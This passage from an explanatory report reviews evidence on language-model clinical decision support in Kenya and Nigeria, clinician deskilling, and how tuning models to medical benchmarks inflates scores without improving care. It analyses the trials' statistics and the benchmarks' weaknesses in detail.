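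The biggest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the physicians saw only what the clinician had written down. If an alert prompts a clinician to record that a child has no rash, the note improves even if she had already checked and not written it down. This is less of a problem for treatment, since a prescription in the record is usually what the patient receives.

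The difference in patients' own reports was smaller and not statistically significant. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the software said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, so nearly all had a stake in the result.

### How often harmful advice gets through

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm from the older, push-button version. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had asked for the fullest form of advice. For each visit they compared the clinician's first notes, the AI's reply and the final notes.

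In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) cite the study as finding harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and say clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 59% of those. The 7.8% is correct and corresponds to 115 visits in which reviewers found potentially harmful advice. The 59% is slightly too high. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, a total of 67 out of 115, or 58%, which is the figure Agweyu and colleagues give. The 59% apparently comes from adding the rounded percentages, 22% and 37%.

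Agweyu and colleagues contrast the 58% figure for harmful advice with the 22% of beneficial advice that clinicians followed, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. Taken at face value, this alarming result would mean that clinicians were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad.

However, the two percentages measure different behaviour. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions. For example, the AI had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's first notes. A clinician "adopts" such advice by changing nothing, whereas she usually has to change her plan to benefit from good advice. Some of the 67 cases are therefore clinicians' own mistakes that the AI failed to correct. The Spanish study of simulated consultations had a similar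 problem, since doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion.

The harm ratings are also uncertain. The reviewers classed 37 of the 115 cases as major concerns and 78 as minor, and one reviewer made ten of the 37 major ratings. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had been harmed. Even so, wrong medicines were the most common problem, in 54 cases, and the AI left out a critical possible diagnosis in 37 cases.

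Harmful advice was about as common for children as for adults. Adding up the study's age groups gives 44 cases among 575 patients under 18 (7.7%) and 71 among 894 adults (7.9%). The harmful advice reached the final notes in 29 of the 44 cases involving children (66%) and 38 of the 71 involving adults (54%), but these numbers are too small to show that clinicians defer more when the patient is a child.

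Some of the AI's mistakes came from a lack of local context. It expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. For a five-year-old who had snored and had a runny nose for a month, it focused on sinusitis and left out enlarged adenoids. In another child's case, however, it identified chronic soiling as a possible sign of constipation, and the clinician examined the child again and started treatment.

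### Better notes, but no proven benefit to patients

The strongest test of AI Consult is a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the newer version between April and July 2025. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the AI with one patient could use it with the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347, of whom 38% were under 18.

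The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two family physicians judged each reported event.

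The notes improved, as in the earlier study. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds that the officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about four cents.

Treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the software (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), even though the AI group had more failures. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is true of the adjusted odds but not of the count.

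#### How the two figures can disagree

The raw percentages pool all the clinics. The adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that lets each clinic and each officer have a different underlying failure rate, so it relies mainly on comparisons between officers at the same clinic.

The distinction matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, officers without the AI saw 585 of the trial's patients and officers with it saw 90. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If patients at some clinics were sicker, or more likely to come back, the group with more patients at those clinics would have more failures for reasons unrelated to the AI.

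An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 10 of 250 (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) | 34 of 1,250 (2.7%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients treated with its help attended the clinic that had sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The uneven patient numbers make it the most likely explanation for the Kenyan result, although differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

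The trial's estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the statistical method pulls uncertain estimates from small clinics towards the overall average, so these 14 results are not independent confirmations.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not establish a benefit. Expressed as risks, it ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and an effect that large now looks unlikely. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

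There are ordinary reasons why better notes might not lead to fewer treatment failures. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so even perfect advice could have helped few of them by this measure. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of controlling blood pressure. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the software.

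#### The results for children

The trial did not detect any difference in the AI's effect between age groups. Its most specific results for children concern acute malnutrition in those under five:

| | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with malnutrition | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

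Neither difference was significant. The intervals are so wide that the AI could have halved the odds of a diagnosis or raised them by more than half. The raw and adjusted figures for diagnosis again show effects in opposite directions.

The trial offers even less evidence about the sickest infants. Only 5% of its patients were under one year old. It also excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, so it probably would not have included a feverish three-week-old, for whom a wrong answer is most dangerous.

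### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, which officers could not dismiss without reading. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases, or 71.6%. Only 82 pieces of advice had fallen short of "safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice. The main problem with red alerts was therefore under-reliance.

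Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so outright rejection accounts for less than a third of the unjustified decisions. In at least 484 of these decisions, the officer had followed at least some of the advice. For instance, an officer might add a missing temperature to the notes but keep an antibiotic that the alert had questioned.

Some of these officers may have had reasons the panel could not see in the record, such as a family that couldn't pay for a test. Past experience may also have made them wary. Clinicians who used the older version reported losing confidence in it when it recommended drugs that were unavailable or outside the local protocol. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong.

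The red alerts also help to explain the puzzling figures from the safety study. A clinician can accept mistaken approval of her plan without effort, but to act on a correct objection she has to order another test, change a prescription or tell a parent that she has changed her mind. Clinicians could therefore appear to follow bad advice more readily than good advice even if they had no particular trust in the AI. Neither study tested this, but it would explain both over-reliance and under-reliance among the same clinicians.

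Making officers more sceptical of AI Consult could therefore do more harm than good, since they already accepted too little of its right advice.

### The Nigerian study and two kinds of judge

The Kenyan reviewers who found better care judged it from notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors who had examined the patients themselves would also find better care. The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. About 17% of the patients were under 15.

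Each visit went through the same steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma questioned the patient and wrote a plan, covering the diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it or left it alone.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the patient afresh, wrote a separate plan and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered eligible patients with relevant symptoms extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.
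5. The physician compared the health worker's two plans, labelled only A and B, and rated the harm each might have caused.

Comparing two plans for the same patient avoids the problem that complicated the Kenyan trial, because both plans address the same illness. Because of a software error, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first until late February, so Abaluck and colleagues used only the 491 later visits for the physicians' ratings.

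The health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of their plans in response to the AI, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little or no improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice lowered that share by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%. Tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The AI had no measurable effect on missing or incorrect diagnoses.

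Three academic physicians who worked only from the records were much more positive. Two of them assessed each of 59 patients. They found errors in about 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the physicians at the clinics found a drop of less than four points, which was not significant.

The academics may have been right, rather than misled by tidy paperwork. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI had recommended more care. The academics had more specialist training and may have better understood the long-term danger. The clinic physicians, however, had met the patients and may have known that they had come for another reason, or doubted that they would keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen the 59 because the clinic physicians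 had rated the original plans as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so the academics' enthusiasm may not extend to ordinary patients.

Laboratory results provide a check that does not depend on either group's opinion. After the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative. But they also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. Abaluck and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well treatment matched the test results.

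Health workers can misapply sound advice. In one case, the AI told a health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was the right one, but the revised plan would have started it without a test.

#### Could the health workers tell good advice from bad?

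Abaluck and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, sort the AI's recommendations by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plans closer together, 35% would have moved them further apart, and the rest had an unclear effect.

Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations. They followed 37% of those that would have brought their decisions closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken them further away (calculated from the study's averages). They distinguished between the two better on prescriptions (52% and 35%), but hardly at all on laboratory tests.

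These rates correspond roughly to *a* and *w* in the simple model from the previous section. Overall, they are so close that the health workers would gain little unless the AI was more accurate than they were. The comparison is loose because the physician's plan was not always right. The clinic physicians also failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection.

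Missing information explains only part of the model's poor advice. Its suggestions about tests improved when the researchers gave it the physician's account of the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

#### The limits of a study without treatment

For ethical reasons, the health workers did not treat any patients, which removed much of what makes clinical decisions difficult. No mother pressed them for an antibiotic, the clinic earned nothing from a prescription, and a careless change to the plan could not hurt anyone. The health workers might have followed the AI less often, or chosen more carefully, if their revised plans had taken effect. They also knew that researchers were watching, and had learned in training that the AI could be wrong.

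In 77% of visits, the health worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician. The AI might help more with the simpler problems that these workers usually handle alone.

The study also had no group that revised its plans without AI advice, so some changes may have come from taking a second look. That would tend to make the AI seem more useful than it was, so it cannot explain why the physicians saw so little benefit. Because the physician treated every patient, the study also cannot show how either of the health worker's plans would have affected patients' health.

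### Losing skill after regular use

All of these studies measured what happened while the AI was available. Clinicians who use it every day may also become worse at working without it, which researchers call *deskilling*. Deskilling would make over-reliance more dangerous, because clinicians need their own skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI software analyses the video and marks possible growths, and is not a language model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared only examinations done without AI, before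 and after four Polish centres began using the software routinely.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

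The drop in detection could have other explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the study compared two three-month periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The patients may have changed, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. The researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, said the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance would also tend to produce this pattern, because unusually high rates usually fall back towards the average.

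Later work has not confirmed the finding. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, with the software in half of the examination rooms, and found no evidence of deskilling. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". The Japanese study was also observational, and a single centre may not represent others. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, describes the evidence as scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, so it found none for language models.

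During the 2025 quality-improvement study, the share of visits in which clinicians' first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among those with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the AI pointed them out, but some may instead have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Researchers could test this by switching the software off for a few weeks and seeing whether the improvement lasted.

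Deskilling would also distort later evaluations. In the illustrative case from the previous section, a clinician who was right 75% of the time alone reached about 91% with a model that was right 90% of the time, a gain of 16 points. Suppose that after a year of regularly using the model, she is right only 65% of the time alone. Her accuracy with the model falls to about 89%, but her gain from it grows to 24 points. A hospital that compared its clinicians' accuracy with and without the model would conclude that the model had become more valuable, although patients were getting slightly worse care.

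## How tuning a model to a benchmark raises its score without improving care

Field studies like those in Kenya and Nigeria take months, so developers usually judge a new model by its benchmark scores. Suppose a model answers 70% of exam questions correctly but is right about only 50% of comparable real patients. A developer tunes it on exam questions, and the figures become 80% and 50%. The original 20-point difference is a gap between two tasks, because a tidy exam question is easier than a patient's notes. The extra ten points are overfitting, because the gain on the exam didn't carry over to patients:

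$$\text{overfitting} = \text{gain on the benchmark} - \text{gain on new cases}.$$

To measure overfitting, researchers therefore have to test a model on both tasks before and after tuning. Most of the best-known studies tested only finished models, so they can show that a score overstates a model's usefulness, but usually not whether tuning is the cause.

### Test questions in the training data

When a benchmark's questions get into the training data, the model may be trained on them many times. After enough repetition, it can produce an answer from the first lines of the question. This raises its benchmark score but doesn't help a patient whose case differs from the one in the question.

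Researchers can detect memorised text by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) measured how often models reproduced runs of 30 or 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models memorised more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts, in this case patient data. This check misses reworded questions. Bahaj and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the text questions in PediatricsMQA, many of which came from existing books and question banks. A model could have learned an answer from the original source without a word-for-word check detecting it.

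Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, using OpenAI's o1-preview and 143 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.59). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, said this makes contamination unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

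The check is weaker than it sounds, because the percentages imply about 109 older cases and only 34 newer ones. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in favour of the newer cases to 23 points in favour of the older ones. Six other cases in the same study are better evidence against memorisation, because their owners had never published them, so that nobody could memorise the answers. The model's median score on them was 97%, though six cases are very few.

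The clearest sign of contamination comes from outside medicine, in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. *Measuring what Matters* reports that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which probably means that the originals had leaked into training data.

### Picking the best of many versions

Developers usually make several versions of a model, varying the training data, settings and instructions, then score them all on the same benchmark and keep the one that scores highest. Even if no version was trained on the test questions, the highest score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

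PediatricsMQA's size shows how much luck matters. It has 3,417 text questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, meaning that it would get 70% right if the benchmark had an endless supply of similar questions. Its score on these particular questions then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{3417}} \approx 0.0078,$$

or about 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose a developer scores 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the truth, which is about 1.5 points. The developer would announce a score of 71.5%, although no version is better than any other.

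In practice the inflation is smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 0.7 points. Choosing the best of 20 versions by overall score is therefore a minor problem on a benchmark this large.

Random error is a serious problem for scores on individual topics. PediatricsMQA covers 131 topics with an average of 26 questions each, so the standard error for a typical topic is about 9 points. If every topic had 26 questions and a model's true accuracy was 70% on each topic, it would score about 46% on its worst topic and 92% on its best by luck alone. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions of a model on a single topic would inflate the score by up to 17 points.

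Bahaj and colleagues found topic scores ranging from 0% to 100% and suggested that such results could guide fine-tuning on weak topics. Some of the weaknesses are probably real, but scores on two topics of average size would have to differ by about 25 points before a developer could be fairly confident that the difference was not due to chance. Several models failing on the same topic is only weak evidence of a real weakness, because they all answered the same few questions, which may be unusually hard or have wrong answers in the key.

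Training a model on a topic's questions also does not necessarily teach it that topic. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a small open model, separately on questions from six medical specialties and tested each version on all six. The version trained on a specialty's questions never did best in that specialty. The highest score in cardiology, 69.9%, came from the version trained on neurology.

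No version came first in its own subject, which suggests that the versions had mostly learned something common to all six sets, such as how to handle this style of question. It doesn't mean that cardiology questions are bad preparation for cardiology, because there would be about a one-in-three chance of this result even if the choice of specialty made no difference.

A developer can easily detect lucky selection by testing the winner on questions kept back, because its luck won't repeat on them. Lucky selection is harder to detect across a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* points out that when many groups compete on one benchmark, the surviving methods are those that happen to suit it, even if every group behaves properly. Only 16.0% of the 445 articles in that review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and without them readers can't tell whether a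 one-point lead is due to chance.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark's mistakes. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from a patient's details. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimates that a later revision, posted by one of the benchmark's authors, replaced about 70% of the original test items and answers. Anyone who chose a model for its score on the first version relied largely on items and answers that the author later replaced.

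### Clues in the options and the wording

Multiple-choice questions contain clues that have nothing to do with the patient. The wrong options may hint at the right one, or a stock phrase may nearly always go with the same disease. A model that practises on thousands of such questions learns these clues because they raise its score. Unlike memorised answers, the clues also work on new questions in the same style, so testing the model on questions kept secret won't reveal that it relies on them. Researchers have to change the questions to find out.

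Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions that pair a short case with a medical image. They picked 175 from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many simply ask for the diagnosis. The researchers then removed the image, shuffled the five options, or replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored as follows:

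| | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options shuffled | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored almost twice that without the image, but lost this advantage when the familiar wrong options were removed. It must have been using the set of options, either as a clue to the answer or to recall a question it had seen before. Real patients don't come with a list of answer options, so the part of the score that depends on them is useless in a clinic.

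The effect of shuffling is less convincing. The fall from 37.7% to 32.0% is only ten questions, and the rise with the image is eight. Gu and colleagues attribute the rise partly to chance, which could also explain the fall.

GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. A doctor would want it to decline, but the benchmark gives no credit for that, so a developer who tuned GPT-4o for a higher score would be teaching it to guess.

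Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert confirmed that this was now the only correct option in 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. After the change, DeepSeek got six fewer of the 68 questions right, ChatGPT 18 fewer and Meta's Llama 26 fewer, according to Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*. In a test of 34 language models, just paraphrasing the questions in common benchmarks made performance significantly worse.

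The medical content of Bedi's questions stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the answer should have noticed that it was missing from the options. But the new questions are also harder, because picking the best of four diagnoses takes less certainty than rejecting all of them. Doctors would probably lose some points too, and without their scores for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from losing a clue.

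Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better than older ones even with the clues removed, so these stress tests do not show that models have learned only tricks.

### Training for only part of the job

Even a genuine gain in score may not help patients if the benchmark leaves out part of a doctor's work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. The review covered language-model benchmarks of every kind, not just medical ones. Its 29 expert reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same article, so the percentages are approximate, but the shortage of realistic tasks is too large to be explained by differences in their judgment.

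A typical exam question includes a complete history, so a model can score well without learning to seek more information. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. As the researchers cut the available information from a full history to a fifth of one, the share of cases that models identified as too incomplete to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The models' lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer. A doctor with so little information would consider more causes and ask, for instance, whether the pain had come on within seconds, a sign of bleeding around the brain.

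An exam question also has one right answer, which is nearly always a diagnosis or a treatment. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,005 decisions about cancer care. In 348 of them, the right response was to ask for a missing fact, such as a tumour's genetic type. For 42.1% of the items, none of the nine recent models they tested gave the right response. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsafe definite answers three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall.

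The 42.1% figure should be interpreted cautiously because, for 419 items, the answer counted as correct was what the doctors in a published case had done, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. On the items based on treatment guidelines, the models jointly failed on 35.7%. Both figures show a gap between tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not tune any model to an exam, so their results are not evidence for or against overfitting.

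#### When every mistake costs the same

Most benchmarks count all errors equally, so the more dangerous of two models can score higher. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 feverish newborns have a serious bacterial infection and the rest have a virus. One model calls every case a virus, so it scores 90% but misses all 100 bacterial infections. Another detects 98 of them but sends 300 of the other 900 babies for hospital tests they don't need, so it scores about 70%.

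| | Correct | Missed infections | Unneeded tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every case a virus | 90.0% | 100 | 0 |
| Looks for infection | 69.8% | 2 | 300 |

A benchmark would rank the first model 20 points higher, though no hospital would use it. If missing an infection is *R* times as bad as an unneeded test, a baby with probability *p* of infection should have the test whenever *pR* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever

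$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

If missing an infection is 100 times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, the doctor should test any baby whose risk is above about 1%. Ordinary accuracy counts the two errors equally, so a model tuned for accuracy learns to recommend testing only when infection is more likely than not.

#### When some of the information is false

Exam questions contain only true statements, but real records contain old mistakes, and patients repeat things they have read online. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a question comes with a plausible falsehood. They collected 10,932 questions from five existing benchmarks and generated a misleading sentence to support each wrong option. They tested 11 model configurations, some of which were the same model set to reason for longer.

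With one false sentence added, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models abandoned about half of the answers they had originally got right, usually for the option the false sentence supported. Falsehoods presented as a guideline, discharge note or official procedure did the most damage, succeeding 69.5% of the time. High scores on the original questions offered little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its right answers and fell to 29.9%. GPT-5.4 started slightly lower, at 81.3%, but abandoned only 36.1% of its right answers.

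When the models were given a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without added sentences. But 18.7% of the answers that were originally right became wrong. The average barely changed because the true sentence corrected about as many answers as the false ones spoiled. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that different patients were getting the wrong advice.

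The fall to 38.0% probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic, where there is usually something to contradict a false statement. It can also be reasonable to believe an official guideline, and Zhou and colleagues did not report how doctors would have done on the same questions. Some of the items may be flawed, since when clinicians and other reviewers checked a sample, the original answer was still clearly correct after the added sentence in only 84.3% of reviews. Still, a panel of 14 judged that 38.2% of the misled responses it reviewed could cause serious harm.

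### When someone else has to ask the question

Benchmarks also leave out the person using the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

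When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a model did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without a model.

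The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well short of 94.9%, often because users had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. Models listed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. Two users sent a model very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and one was advised to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

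Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found almost no relationship between a model's score on a condition and how well its users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% and its users below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

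Nobody had tuned these models to the ten scenarios, so the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% reflects a difference between the tasks, not overfitting. The models are also old now, and the participants were healthy people acting out a script. A doctor would know which symptoms to mention and be better at judging the suggestions. But doctors also leave things out. In Nigeria, the model gave better suggestions about tests when researchers replaced the health workers' description of the patient with a physician's.

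### A model that did well on real cases

The best evidence that high scores carry real information comes from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients and gave their records to OpenAI's o1 model and to two experienced physicians, who each suggested possible diagnoses at three stages of the visit. Two other physicians scored the suggestions without knowing who or what had written them, and they could hardly ever tell. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

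| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, when the record contained the least information. o1 also did better here than the older GPT-4o, just as o1-preview had done better than the older GPT-4 on published puzzles (88.6% against 72.9% on the same 70 cases). At least in this instance, the newer models' advantage on a benchmark carried over to real patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told reporters that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

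Sivanathan and colleagues are more sceptical. They quote Brodeur and colleagues' warning that clinicians had to "clean up" the cases, but that warning was about benchmarks built from teaching and published cases. The model received the emergency records unedited. Sivanathan and colleagues are right, however, that clinicians had written those records, so a trained person had already asked the questions and decided what to write down before the model received them.

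This largely explains how o1 could beat physicians while Bean's participants did worse with a model than without one. Current models seem good at interpreting information that a professional has collected, and much less reliable when they depend on an untrained person to supply it. The Boston study also tested only diagnosis, whereas doctors mostly ask AI tools about treatment. It covered internal and emergency medicine, so it is weak evidence about newborns.

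Even for diagnosis, a better average score may not make a model safer. On a set of 20 teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at including the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the emergency results did not include an analysis of the patients for whom the model failed. The average would not show whether its errors were concentrated in one group, such as people with unusual symptoms.

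### Models tuned to medicine and tried on something new

A few studies have come close to measuring overfitting directly, by comparing medically tuned models with general ones on unfamiliar material. Alaa and colleagues, who matched MedQA questions to real patients' notes, also tested five specialised models from a public leaderboard for medical AI:

| | MedQA | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (general) | 54% | 48% |
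| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% |

Four of the five specialised models beat Llama 3 on the exam questions, but all five did worse than it on the real patient cases. PMY MedLlama scored 21 points higher than Llama 3 on MedQA and 12 points lower on the patient cases. If it was built from Llama 3, as its name suggests, these results would be consistent with severe overfitting. However, the comparison is not controlled, since the specialised models may differ in base model and training method.

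Exam results had some predictive value even for the specialised models. When one of these models answered a MedQA question correctly, its accuracy on the matching patients was 3 to 14 percentage points above its own average.

*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) compared tuned models with general ones on case quizzes from two medical journals. The results varied by model. OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% on the New England Journal of Medicine's cases, compared with 64% for the general Llama 3 model of the same size. The larger OpenBioLLM-70B tied with its general counterpart at 74%. Two other tuned models, med42-70B and JSL-MedMNX-7B-SFT, beat their baselines, the latter by only one or two points. Some small models may have lost the ability to follow instructions, which would lower their scores regardless of their medical knowledge. The cases were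 also published quizzes, so they test whether the benefits of tuning carry over to new questions, but not whether they carry over to a clinic.

Specialised models may lag for reasons other than overfitting. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, attributes their weakness partly to outdated base models and partly to training data that came mostly from research literature instead of patient records.

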